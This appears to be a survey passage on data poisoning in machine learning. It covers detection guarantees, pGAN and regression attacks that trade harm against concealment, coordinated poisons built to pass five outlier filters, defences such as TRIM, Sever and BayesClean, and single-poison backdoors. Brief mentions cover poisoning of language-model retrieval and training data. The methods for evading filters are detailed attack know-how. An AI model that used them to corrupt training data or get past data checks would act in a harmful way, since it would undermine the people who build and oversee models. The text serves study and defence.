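In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) make the much broader claim that effectively poisoning a dataset ensures that a defender can detect the attack. Their theorem covers attacks that alter some training examples so that a trigger later produces a chosen label, and it places no limit on the attacker's computing power.

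The test compares a suspect dataset with one that the defender knows is clean. It determines which labels are plausible for a given input according to each dataset. The defender chooses a score for how badly a label fits an input. A label's p-value is the share of reference examples that fit at least as badly, so a low p-value means that the label is implausible. The labels with p-values above a threshold r form the prediction set.

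Suppose a picture of a military jet contains a small coloured square, and the attacker wants the model to call it an airliner. The p-values might be:

| Label | Clean dataset | Poisoned dataset | Smaller of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military jet | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Airliner | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the label set from the clean dataset contains only "military jet" and the set from the poisoned dataset contains only "airliner". The sets have no label in common, so the test flags the picture. In general, the defender takes the smaller of each label's two p-values and flags the input if the largest of these is at or below the threshold.

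The proof has two parts, and the first follows almost directly from the definition of an effective attack. For the triggered input, the attacker's label must have a p-value below r under the clean data and be the only label with a p-value above r under the poisoned data. The clean and poisoned prediction sets therefore never have a label in common.

The second part shows that finding no shared label is unlikely to happen by chance. If the order of examples within each dataset carries no information and the two datasets are independent, the probability is at most 1 − (1 − r)², which is 9.75% for r = 0.05. If an attack works on average, the defender will find no shared label much more often than expected by chance.

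Esfandiari and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign photographs. They trained networks on clean and poisoned versions of each dataset, then applied the test to 500 new images with the trigger and 500 without it. These are the results at a threshold of 0.05:

| Dataset | Poison rate | Attack success rate | Triggered images missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
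| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0% |

The test missed fewer of the triggered images as the attacks became more successful. Missing an attack that hardly ever works, as in the first GTSRB row, does little harm. The poison rates may understate how much poison the networks were trained on, because the researchers chose new random images to poison in each pass through the data.

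They also tested gradient matching, the clean-label attack by Geiping and colleagues, which succeeded in 35 of 100 trials at a poison rate of 1.1%. With a threshold of 0.15, the test missed 9% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. The attack changes the training images only faintly, but the test could usually detect its effect on the target's classification.

The test needs data that the developer knows to be clean, so these results don't show that it can find poison in any dataset taken from the web. In the main experiments, this was a clean version of the entire training set. A developer who had one could train on it instead, or find the poison by comparing the two versions. The method would be more useful if a small clean sample were enough, but Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much clean data it requires.

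The test also examines an input whose classification the poison has changed. In the backdoor experiments, the researchers supplied new images containing the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to find it in the training data or wait until someone used it.

The theorem doesn't cover attacks that add examples instead of altering existing ones. Its definition of success also doesn't fit indiscriminate attacks, which have no trigger or chosen label. The theorem shows that a poisoned example can't be interchangeable with clean data in the statistical sense, but it doesn't establish whether each poison, considered alone, could have the same distribution as a clean example. Such poisons might pass every filter that scores examples separately.

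### Why detectable poison can still go undetected

A difference that is detectable in principle may take too much computation to find. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) raises this problem for attacks that poison the documents a language model retrieves while answering a question, rather than its training data. The argument is similar in both cases. If a small share of the retrieved text determines the answer, that share must have an unusually large influence. But it is still an open question whether an attacker could make that influence computationally infeasible to detect.

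*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) describes conditions under which no detector based on dominant directions or the curvature of the loss can find a backdoor, including cases where examples are nearly identical in feature space. This is consistent with the theorem by Esfandiari and colleagues, because their test compares the suspect data with a clean reference.

*TraceGuard* (2026) starts from the properties that an attacker can't remove without substantially weakening the attack. It focuses on the relationships between poisoned examples that share an attack pattern, since those relationships may persist even when each example looks clean. Han and colleagues' method for finding clean-label poisons also relies on similarities between them. They suggest that an attacker could respond by making the poisons more varied, but that this would make each one less effective.

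## What happens when an attacker trades damage for concealment by degrees?

An attacker can give up some of a poison's harm for a better chance of passing a filter. In two studies, a single adjustable number, α, sets this trade-off. The first study covers attacks on image classifiers, and the second covers attacks on regression models, which predict a number. A low α makes the attack more harmful in the first study but better hidden in the second.

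### A generator with two opponents

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into fake examples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an example is genuine. The pGAN attack, from *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019), adds a third network, a classifier that stands in for the victim's model. The classifier trains on a mixture of clean examples and the generator's fakes, which serve as the poisons.

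Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate that a poison x is genuine, ℓ(x) the classifier's loss on x, and λ the poison rate in the mixture. The generator tries to minimise the average, over its poisons, of

α log(1 − D(x)) − (1 − α) λ ℓ(x)

The first term falls when a poison fools the discriminator, and the second falls when the classifier fits the poison poorly. At α = 1, the second term disappears and the generator imitates the class whose label the poisons carry. At α = 0, the objective does not penalize outliers.

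pGAN measures harm by the loss on the poisons themselves. This measure is cruder than the one used in bilevel optimisation, but it avoids working out how the victim's training would respond to each poison. Once trained, the generator can also produce as many poisons as the attacker wants.

In a two-dimensional demonstration with two slightly overlapping classes, the poisons at α = 0 lay far from their labeled class and did a lot of harm to a logistic regression. At α = 0.2, they lay near the overlap, where most would not count as outliers, but they did much less harm.

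### pGAN on handwritten digits

In the main experiment, the victim's network learned to tell 3s from 5s using 500 MNIST images of each digit. The attacker knew the training data and the type of model, and replaced some genuine 5s with poisons labelled "5". Before training, the defender applied the outlier filter that Paudice and colleagues had used against bilevel poisons, with its threshold set to keep 95% of genuine images. The reported errors therefore measure the damage that remained after filtering.

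At α = 0.1, the lowest setting in this test, the error rose from 2.5% without poison to more than 12% at a poison rate of 40%. Higher values of α did less damage. A rate of 40% is extreme, especially since all the poisons were labelled "5", which made 400 of the 500 images with that label fake.

Muñoz-González and colleagues also attacked a network that distinguished sneakers from ankle boots in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing photographs. The attack did less damage there, even though the error without poisoning was higher, at 4.75%. A model that separates two classes well is therefore not necessarily harder to poison.

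The filter barely helped against these poisons. For every α of 0.1 or more, it removed a smaller share of the poisons than of the genuine images, so filtering slightly raised the poison rate. The generator had learned to avoid unusual images, but genuine handwriting includes some. Many of the poisons made at α = 0.3 looked like a 5 with a different upper stroke, so most of their pixels matched real 5s. Even at α = 0, the filter did not remove a very high share of the poisons, perhaps because 3s and 5s are so similar.

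*De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that did better. It starts with a small set of trusted examples, generates more like them, and uses both to train a model that imitates one trained on clean data. It then flags examples that this model scores unusually low. The detector caught about 70% of pGAN poisons made at α = 0.5 from CIFAR-10 photographs. The outlier filter was tested on different images, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but this one shows that α alone doesn't determine the risk of detection. Chen and colleagues also report that poisons made with a higher α were harder to detect.

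Random label flipping makes no attempt at concealment, so comparing pGAN with it would be unfair. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore designed a harder-to-detect version that relabels only images already close to the other class. pGAN at α = 0.1 did more damage than these concealed flips. It also gave the attacker more control because it mainly caused one kind of error, while the flips caused errors in both directions.

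With the poison rate fixed at 20%, the damage relative to a clean model shrank as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Muñoz-González and colleagues attribute this to the greater stability of models trained on more data, but warn that large datasets may still be vulnerable to targeted attacks and backdoors.

Their last experiment gives some support to this warning. They trained pGAN on 3s and 5s alone, then used its poisons against a network that had learned all ten digits from 10,000 images. At a poison rate of 4%, the share of 3s the network misread as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly. Only about one test image in ten is a 3, so misreading an extra 12% of them adds about 1.2 percentage points to the overall error. The poison was also less diluted than it seems from the overall rate, because there were 400 poisons and a typical sample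 of 10,000 MNIST digits contains only about 900 5s.

### Putting harm and concealment on the same scale

The balance in pGAN depends on λ as well as α. When Muñoz-González and colleagues trained the generator with a low λ, the attack was weaker, even though they kept α at 0.2 and later injected the same amount of poison. A low λ shrinks the harm term, so the generator mostly learns to fool the discriminator. They therefore recommend a high λ during training, even if the attacker expects to inject only a little poison.

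The second study, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, treats this as a problem to solve before comparing different values of α. Its attacker chooses poisons to maximise

α L_val(θ\*) − (1 − α) R

where L_val(θ\*) is the same measure of harm as in bilevel optimisation and R is a penalty for being detectable. At α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage.

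The penalty is based on how far a poison lies from the clean model's prediction. Let r be this distance and σ the typical distance for clean examples (their standard deviation around the prediction). Carnerero-Cano and colleagues shift the clean model up by σ and down by σ, calculate the poisons' average squared error for each shifted model, and multiply the two errors. For a single poison, the result is proportional to

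(r² − σ²)²

In units of σ⁴, the penalty is 1 for a poison exactly on the clean model's prediction, 0 at a distance of σ, 9 at 2σ and 64 at 3σ. It therefore pushes the poisons towards a distance of σ, where they still influence the model but look unremarkable. If the clean errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of genuine examples lie more than σ from the prediction.

The penalty and the damage can differ greatly in size. In a demonstration without correction, the poisons were outliers at α = 1 but jumped to ordinary positions at 0.6, and reducing α further made little difference, because the penalty was so large that it dominated as soon as it had any weight. To prevent this, the attacker divides the penalty by the largest value it reaches in an attack with α = 1, and divides the damage by the model's error before the current batch of poisons is added. The poisons then move gradually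 from conspicuous to ordinary as α falls. This makes α easier to interpret, but it still measures the attacker's priorities, not the probability of being caught.

### Three defences against the regression attack

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on datasets of loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, with 253 to 9,868 training examples. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence, and poisoned up to 45% of the examples. The researchers justify such high rates by pointing out that many industrial sensors come from the same few suppliers, so an attacker who finds one flaw can compromise many of them with little extra effort.

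Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) developed one of the defences, TRIM, for linear regression in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. The defender estimates how many examples are poisoned and fits a model to a random subset that leaves out that many. The defender then keeps the examples with the smallest errors, refits the model to them, and repeats until the error stops changing. Against the attacks of the time, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the clean model's at poison rates of up to 20%.

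Jagielski and colleagues also prove an error limit for the best possible trimmed fit, although TRIM may not find that fit. In ordinary linear regression with a poison ratio ε, the fit's average error on some share 1 − ε of the clean examples is at most 1/(1 − ε) times the clean model's. At a ratio of 20%, the limit is 1.25 times the clean model's error on 80% of the clean examples. At a poison rate of 40%, which is a ratio of 67%, the limit rises to three times the clean model's error and covers only a third of the clean examples.

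The second defence, Huber regression, uses squared error for small mistakes and a linear penalty for large ones, so that extreme examples have less influence. It can work well against conspicuous poison. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) attacked models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Their poisons moved the recorded dose from one end of the allowed range to the other. At a poison rate of about 2%, the average error of most models rose by about 15% to 32%, but Huber regression's rose by less than 1%, from 8.40 to 8.46. Against the less extreme poisons of Jagielski and colleagues, however, its error in one test on house prices was 3.28 times that of an undefended model.

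The third defence was Sever, which removes examples whose gradients stand out along a shared direction.

Without a defence, the regression attack did more damage at higher values of α on all four datasets. To compare defences, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues calculate a defence gain, the percentage by which a defence reduces the error of the undefended model. A negative gain means that the defence makes things worse. The results for linear regression followed this pattern:

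| Attacker's setting | Damage without a defence | Effect of the defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α = 1, no concealment | Highest | Some helped at low poison rates, for example below 15%, and did harm above that |
| α = 0.3, partly concealed | Intermediate | Generally poor protection |
| α = 0.1, mostly concealed | Lowest | Most left the model worse than no defence |

Huber regression did badly at all three settings on every dataset except energy use. The researchers also attacked small neural networks on the loan and heart disease data. The undefended networks had larger errors than the linear models, and most defences again failed against concealed attacks.

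### Why the defences did harm

All three defences treat an example with a large error or gradient as suspect, but the concealed poisons had neither. In a demonstration with one input variable, TRIM discarded several genuine examples and none of the poisons. A line fitted to the remaining data was further from the clean line than one fitted to all the data.

Large amounts of poison can also shift the model so far that genuine examples have larger errors than poisons. In another demonstration, TRIM started to miss poisons when the poison rate reached about 24%, even though the defender knew exactly how many there were. This helps explain why some defences failed at high poison rates even against attacks with no concealment.

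Some of the harm may have come from the defences' settings. TRIM and Sever have to be given the number of examples to discard, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set them to discard 40% regardless of the true poison rate. At a rate of 10%, a filter that caught every poison would still have to delete a third of the clean data to reach 40%. Müller and colleagues had found, on three datasets with 4% poison, that TRIM's error rose both when the estimate of the poison rate was too low, which left poisons in the data, and when it was too high, which removed useful clean examples.

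But a poor estimate can't explain the failures at poison rates near 40%, where the setting was about right. The shift in the model is a more likely cause of those failures.

### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that needs neither an estimate of the poison rate nor a set of trusted examples. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a range of plausible values for each example instead of a single number. The width of the range reflects the noise in the data and the uncertainty about the model's parameters. BayesClean discards examples that lie too far from the centre of their range.

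Poison tends to widen these ranges. If the poisons follow a different pattern from the clean data, no single line fits both, so the estimated noise rises. The cut-off adapts to the data, so the number of discarded examples isn't fixed in advance. In the demonstration where TRIM failed above 24% poison, BayesClean still filtered out the poisons at 30%.

On the four real datasets, BayesClean performed about as well as the other defences when there was little poison and the attacker didn't try to hide it. It did better than most of them when the poison rate exceeded 20% to 30%, including against concealed attacks. DUTI, a defence that uses a small set of trusted examples, also did well except on house prices. BayesClean was competitive on neural networks too, but they remained harder to defend.

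The attacker in these tests did not design the poisons to get past BayesClean. The penalty R pushes well-hidden poisons to about one standard deviation from the clean prediction, but BayesClean's cut-off was half of its own standard deviation, which is usually larger. An attacker who knew this could place the poisons closer to the centre, though they would probably do less damage. Such a narrow cut-off must also exclude many genuine examples.

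### Raw damage and surviving damage

An attack's raw damage is the harm it does when nobody filters the data, and its surviving damage is the harm that remains after the defence filters it. More extreme poisons usually do more raw damage but are easier to filter out, so surviving damage can be greatest for moderately extreme poisons.

Frederickson and colleagues give the clearest example. They trained a linear classifier on 50 clean points in two dimensions and one poison. The attacker limited how far the poison could lie from its nearest clean neighbour, and the defender discarded any point whose nearest neighbour was beyond a threshold. Without poison, the classifier's accuracy was 96.1%:

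| Defender's distance threshold | Accuracy under the most damaging attack |
| --- | --- |
| No filter | 87.8% |
| 5 | 93.9% |
| 3 | 94.2% |
| 1 | 94.1% |

The poison stayed in the data and did its full damage as long as the attacker's limit was below the defender's threshold, but once the limit exceeded the threshold, the filter removed the poison and the damage disappeared. The attacker's best choice was therefore to stay just inside the threshold. Tightening the threshold from 5 to 1 hardly reduced the surviving damage, and a tight threshold also rejects genuine examples when the data change over time.

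Most filters don't have such a sharp boundary from the attacker's point of view. Suppose that strength is the size of the poisons' average gradient and that damage follows the quadratic law, so that it grows with the square of strength times the share of poisons that pass. With some made-up pass rates, the result might be:

| Strength of each poison | Share that passes the filter | Raw damage | Surviving damage |
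| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 30% | 16 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 1% | 64 | 0.006 |

Poisons of strength 2 do the most harm overall. The strongest poisons would do the most damage if none were detected, but they do the least after detection because only 1% of them pass. If 30% had passed, they would have done the most harm by far. Harm peaks at an intermediate strength only if detection rises faster than damage as poisons get stronger.

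Detection did not rise that fast in every experiment. In the pGAN tests on digits, the filter missed most poisons at every setting, so raising α above 0.1 reduced the damage without making the poisons any harder for that filter to detect. Gradient Canceling's unclipped poisons did more damage than its clipped ones, even after Sever filtered both.

The regression results leave the question open because an attack with a negative defence gain doesn't necessarily do the most damage after the defence is applied. Suppose an aggressive attack raises the error to 0.5, and a defence with a gain of 40% reduces it to 0.3. A concealed attack might raise the error to only 0.2, and a defence with a gain of −20% would increase it to 0.24, which is still less than the 0.3 left by the aggressive attack.

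*PCDM* (2026) recommends a moderate noise setting for an attack on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending in updates instead of data. More noise lowered accuracy further but also increased the distance between the malicious updates and the others. That distance indicates how visible the attack is, but not how much damage would survive a particular defence.

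The best setting also depends on what the developer does after finding a poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that a developer who detects an attack may throw away the whole training set, so the attacker needs every poison to go undetected. If each of 100 poisons independently has a 1% chance of being caught, the chance that all go undetected is 37%, and at 5% each it is 0.6%. This strongly favours concealment, but the developer can discard the whole set at the first detection only if false alarms are rare. The filter in the main pGAN tests flagged about 5% of genuine images, so a single flagged image would have been no reason to suspect an attack.

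## Can coordinated poisons do serious damage and still pass the filters?

An attacker can plan poisons as a group instead of hiding each one separately. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang did this in 2018, and their results are the strongest evidence that harmful poisons don't have to stand out. At a poison ratio of 3%, they raised the error of a linear spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier of IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%, even though the defender filtered the data first.

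### Results against five filters

Four of the filters are familiar: distance from the class centre, the slab, training loss and distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. The fifth, the SVD (singular value decomposition) filter, finds a few directions that account for most of the variation in the inputs and discards examples that lie far outside them. The defender used one filter at a time, fitted it to the clean and poisoned data together, and discarded 5% of each class. These filters defeated every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tested.

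They developed three attacks. The influence attack moves the poisons step by step in the direction that raises the test loss, as earlier bilevel attacks did. The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for a minimum, starts from a bad model and looks for poisons that make training produce that model. The min–max attack repeatedly adds the permitted example that the current model fits worst. It improves on the attack that Steinhardt and colleagues derived along with their certificate.

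An attacker may not know which filter to expect, so Koh and colleagues scored each attack by its result against whichever filter worked best. Where the table gives a result for the "best of five", the error under the other four filters was at least as high:

| Attack at a 3% ratio | Task | Filter | Error after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | Enron spam | Best of five | 18.3% |
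| KKT | Enron spam | Best of five | 22.6% |
| Min–max | Enron spam | Best of five | 23.7% |
| Strongest attack | IMDB reviews | Best of five | 29% |
| Min–max | Ten MNIST digits | Class-centre distance | 15.2% |
| Min–max | Ten MNIST digits | Training loss | 13.7% |
| Influence, simpler version with ungrouped poisons | Enron spam | Training loss or SVD | At most 11% |
| Min–max, without decoy parameters | Enron spam | Training loss | 10.0% |

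The attacks also differed greatly in computing time. The influence attack took 286 minutes to reach 17% error on the spam task, while the KKT attack took 27 seconds. The influence attack was too slow to run on the IMDB data.

### Why grouped poisons look normal

Some filters evaluate an example by the data around it, so an attacker can change the result by supplying that data. The neighbour filter is the simplest case. If six poisons are at the same point, each has five neighbours at a distance of zero, however far they all are from the clean data.

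Grouping also helps against two other filters. Fitting a whole cluster reduces a model's training loss more than fitting one isolated example, so grouped poisons are more likely to end up with a low loss. The SVD filter is also more likely to treat the cluster's direction as normal.

Koh and colleagues prove that grouping the poisons need not weaken them for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression. The reason is easiest to see with the hinge loss, which is 1 − m for an example with margin m below 1, and zero for larger margins. When the margin is below 1, the example's gradient is −yx, whatever the size of its loss. Ten poisons labelled "spam" with margins below 1 therefore have the same total gradient as ten copies of their average. If the feasible set for each class is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members, that average also passes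 the filter.

The attacker therefore needs only two distinct points, one for each class. In the spam experiment, a 3% ratio meant about 124 poisons. A support vector machine with k classes may need k(k − 1) distinct points, or 90 for ten digits. The proof assumes that rearranging the poisons doesn't change the feasible set, though in practice grouping them tends to change it in the attacker's favour.

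### Staying inside the stable filters

Grouping poisons does little to corrupt the class-centre and slab filters, because a few poisons hardly move the average of a large class. But that stability lets the attacker use the clean data to work out the feasible set, meaning the points that will pass the filters, and then search it for the most harmful examples.

In the spam experiment, Koh and colleagues gained only a few percentage points by updating the feasible set to allow for the poisons' effect on it. The update helped more when they used much more poison against a classifier of the digits 1 and 7. At a 30% poisoning ratio, the influence attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points with a fixed feasible set and by 7.5 points with an updated one.

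Word counts must also be whole numbers, and rounding a poison's counts tends to move it away from the class centre. A count of 0.5 becomes 0 or 1, for example, which raises its average square from 0.25 to 0.5. Over thousands of words, these increases can push the poison past the threshold. Koh and colleagues allowed for rounding in advance, which increased the error their attack caused by a few percentage points.

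### Decoy parameters

The training-loss filter is harder to plan for because its feasible set depends on the model the defender ends up with. Koh and colleagues therefore choose that model first, by looking for decoy parameters that have high test error but low loss on the clean training data.

To find a decoy, they take test examples that the clean model fits poorly, flip their labels and train on the clean data plus these flipped examples. The clean model already agrees with many of the flipped labels, so the added data reinforce its existing mistakes. Because the decoy minimises the loss on this combined set (again leaving out the penalty on large parameters), it satisfies

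clean loss of decoy ≤ clean loss of original model + r × (original model's loss on the flipped examples)

where r is the number of flipped examples divided by the number of clean ones. Both r and the loss that it multiplies are usually small, so the decoy fits the clean training data almost as well as the original model does. A decoy with a much higher clean loss would be a poor choice, since a small amount of poison probably couldn't make training settle there.

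The KKT attack then searches for poisons whose gradients cancel the clean gradient at the decoy, which is the reachability condition described earlier. The attacker can also require each poison to have a low loss at the decoy. If the attack works, the trained model will be close to the decoy, so these low-loss poisons will pass the loss filter.

A poison can have a low loss and still do damage. With the hinge loss, a poison with a margin of 0.9 has a loss of only 0.1, but its gradient is as large as it would be at a margin of −5, where the loss is 6. The poison can therefore keep the model's parameters where they are, even though the model classifies it correctly.

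This explains why the min–max attack did so much worse without decoys. It chose poisons that the current model fitted badly, and at a low poison ratio the final model could still fit them badly. The loss filter then removed many of them, and those that remained did little harm if the model had fitted the clean data at their expense. Koh and colleagues also found that training didn't have to reach the decoy exactly. An attack that aimed for a very bad decoy and fell short sometimes did more damage than one that reached a milder decoy.

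### Can regularisation help the attacker?

Stronger regularisation, meaning a heavier penalty on large parameters, can increase the damage from poisoning, even though it limits how far one example can move a model. Koh and colleagues varied the penalty on the spam classifier from a tenth to ten times the value the attacker assumed. With the class-centre filter in place, the error generally rose with the penalty. The poisons and the filter's decisions were the same each time, so the difference came entirely from what the model learned.

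They attribute this to strong regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting both the clean and poisoned data well. A more flexible spam classifier might fit the poisons by giving large weights to a few words that are rare in clean mail. A strong penalty on large weights discourages this, so the model has to change the weights it uses for ordinary mail.

The effect varied by attack and filter. At the weakest penalty, the influence attack caused less than 10% error against the class-centre filter, but the min–max attack caused 22%. Increasing the penalty could also make the loss filter more effective, because the model then differed from the one the attacker had planned for and some poisons no longer had a low loss.

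Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion about regularisation. Koh and colleagues cite image experiments by Demontis and colleagues in which attacks worked better against weakly regularised models. Those experiments used no filters and had few training examples relative to the number of features. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) argues that tests with a fixed regularisation penalty overstate models' vulnerability, since a developer would choose the penalty after the poison had entered the data. When the researchers allowed for this, the chosen penalty rose with the amount of poison and reduced the damage.

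*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) reports a similar benefit for neural networks when the developer uses a small trusted dataset to set the penalties. The penalties rose most in the later layers, where indiscriminate attacks had the greatest effect. These findings are compatible with the spam results because nobody in the spam experiments adjusted the penalty in response to the attack. Regularisation seems to help a developer who can tune it on clean data, but raising the penalty as a precaution may backfire.

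### How much the attacker needs to know

The main results describe the worst case set out earlier, in which the attacker knows the data and the training procedure. Taking away the test data weakened the attacks on the spam classifier but didn't stop them:

| Attack | Error when the attacker knows the test data | Error when the attacker has only the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% |
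| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Min–max | 23.7% | 19.0% |

An attacker's wrong guesses about training mattered mainly when the developer used the loss filter. Koh and colleagues tested the attacks on a developer who made only one pass through the data and another who used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. The attacks stayed effective against the other four filters, but the loss filter significantly reduced the damage. An attacker could allow a wider safety margin by requiring each poison to have a lower loss, though this would probably reduce the damage.

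These poisons also lack some kinds of stealth. A person might find them odd, and a clean test set would reveal the damage. Their grouping could also make them detectable. In the text experiments, each rounded poison appeared two or three times, so a search for exact duplicates could have found them. Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker could avoid this by adding a little random noise. A search for near-duplicates might still find the poisons, but ordinary mail also contains many near-duplicates, such as newsletters and mass-mailed spam.

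The defender also never combined the five filters. The attacker designed the poisons to pass all of them, but a combination might have caught those that narrowly failed at least one.

### Defences that look for coordination

Sever is well suited to defending against this attack, because the poisons sit at two locations and those at the same location have very similar gradients. In the spam tests by Diakonikolas and colleagues, two or three rounds of filtering kept the error far below 24%, though in the worst cases it was still more than twice the clean error.

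Their results also qualify the original finding, because no single version of the attack they tried on the spam data defeated all the alternative defences. Those defences were a different set from the original five filters, and some measured gradients, which the attack hadn't been designed to disguise.

The defences differed more on synthetic data. With 1.5% poison, the most effective attack against a loss filter raised the filter's error above 30%, while Sever nearly matched the clean error of 5.8%. The most effective attacks against Sever raised its error to at most 9.05%. These attacks came from a fixed collection, so one designed around Sever might do more damage.

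Koh and colleagues doubted that a more realistic model of clean data would solve the problem, because for many natural distributions even a perfect model would still let an attacker skew the averages. Some later defences therefore change how the model is trained. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists grouped poisons as one reason distance-based filters fail, and proposes a training method that reduces the effect of poisons.

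Another defense limits how many models each poison can affect. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the data into many parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote, so one added example can change only one model's vote. This limit still holds when attackers group the poisons or make them look ordinary.

Lu and colleagues tested this defence against Gradient Canceling at a poison ratio of 0.8%, using 1,200 models. On MNIST, it reduced the attack's damage to accuracy from 8.25 percentage points to 4.68 for logistic regression, and from 2.25 to 1.29 for a fully connected neural network. But each model had so little training data that the network's clean accuracy fell from 98.04% to 94.65%. As a result, the network under attack was less accurate with the defence (about 93.4%) than without it (about 95.8%).

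Researchers have also built attacks to survive a wide range of filters on language models' training data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports one that survived 11 defences, but it is designed to plant particular behaviours, so it doesn't extend the result on overall accuracy.

### Does the attack work on deep networks?

Koh and colleagues tested only linear classifiers and left deep networks as an open question. Their method relies on both the attacker and the developer finding the parameters with the lowest training loss. Training a neural network may lead to many different sets of parameters, so poisons that work for one random starting point may fail for another.

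Lu and colleagues came closest to extending the KKT attack with Gradient Canceling, which adapts it to other loss functions. Their results on ResNet-18 show that coordinated poisons can substantially damage a deep network.

However, that experiment had no filter. On MNIST with 3% poison, clipping the pixel values and applying Sever together removed more than half of the damage to both neural networks tested. Lu and colleagues didn't constrain their poisons to pass the five filters from the spam experiment, so their results extend the method to deep networks but don't show that 3% poison can pass all those filters there and still add about 20 points to the error.

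The KKT attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) calculates a lower bound on the number of poisons needed to produce the models the KKT attack reached on the digits 1 and 7. The attack used far more poisons than this bound. Part of the gap could be due to a loose bound, but the researchers take the gap as a sign that the attack was inefficient.

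### The limit that remains

The spam and review experiments refute the claim that serious damage requires individually anomalous poisons, at least for linear classifiers and these five filters. They don't remove the limit that the feasible set places on damage. Leaving aside the penalty on large parameters, a model that minimises the loss on the combined data must satisfy

rise in clean loss ≤ ε × (fall in the poisons' average loss)

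where ε is the poison ratio and both changes are measured from the clean model to the poisoned one. Otherwise the clean model would have had a lower total loss, and training would have kept it. To raise the average clean loss by 0.21 at a 3% ratio, the poisons' average loss has to fall by at least 7.

Damaging poisons must therefore fit the clean model badly, even if they fit the poisoned model well. The loss filter missed them because the defender had trained it on the poisoned data. A model trained only on trusted data could expose them, but Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small trusted set would be enough to do this without the filter also rejecting many unusual clean examples.

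If the feasible set contains no examples that fit the clean model so badly, the attacker can't do that much damage. The results on two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, are consistent with this. Steinhardt and colleagues had certified some protection for both tasks, and the new attacks were less effective on them than on the text data. Koh and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to the text's many dimensions and less separable classes.

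The damage also depends on the loss function. If a developer could directly minimise the number of training errors, poisons at a 3% ratio could add at most 3 percentage points to the error on the clean training data, because the clean model's only extra errors would be on the poisons. The hinge loss has no upper limit, so one poison with a loss of 10 under the clean model can outweigh several clean emails that would fall just on the wrong side of the boundary. Minimising errors directly is computationally hard, and a loss function with an upper limit could give the attacker another way to do damage, since training might get stuck at a bad minimum.

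## Do targeted attacks and backdoors escape the trade-off?

The inequality at the end of the last section limits how far the clean loss can rise but doesn't require it to rise. Targeted attacks and backdoors use poisons that the model can fit without changing how it handles ordinary inputs. They escape the trade-off between stealth and overall damage because they don't attempt overall damage, but they may still face a trade-off between success rate and detectability.

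### Why clean accuracy can stay the same

An ordinary test set contains almost no inputs with the trigger. If one test input in 100,000 contains it, even a backdoor that always works lowers accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points. In *Pick your Poison*, Nils Lukas and Florian Kerschbaum planted six kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers. The clean model was 95.3% accurate, and the backdoored models ranged from 94.7% to 95.4%.

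The model also has to learn the trigger without changing how it treats everything else. This is possible in a linear spam filter, which gives each word a weight and scores an email by adding up the weights of its words. Suppose a word never occurs in ordinary mail, and the attacker adds a training email that contains only this word and has the label "legitimate". Training gives the word a weight that favours legitimate mail. Since no ordinary email contains the word, the new weight never affects an ordinary score. The clean loss is flat in the direction of this weight, so the weight can change a lot with no excess risk.

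Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that this holds for linear classifiers and linear regression whenever the poison lies entirely in a direction that the clean data don't use, such as a pixel that is black in every image. They tested this by adding a column of zeros to their datasets. On 100 test examples, the clean and poisoned models made the same predictions to two decimal places.

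Most poisons also contain ordinary features, whose weights shift a little. The shift tends to be small because the model can soon fit the poisons using the trigger alone, after which the poisons' gradients shrink. A targeted attack has no trigger and relies instead on having a linear effect on the chosen input but a quadratic effect on the average, as described earlier.

### When one poison is enough

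Peinemann and colleagues also show that a single poisoned training example can install a backdoor, even if the attacker has seen none of the other examples. But the attacker does need to know the model type, the training algorithm, the number of training examples n, the length R of the longest possible input, the strength of the penalty on large parameters, and a bound B on the size of the model's outputs.

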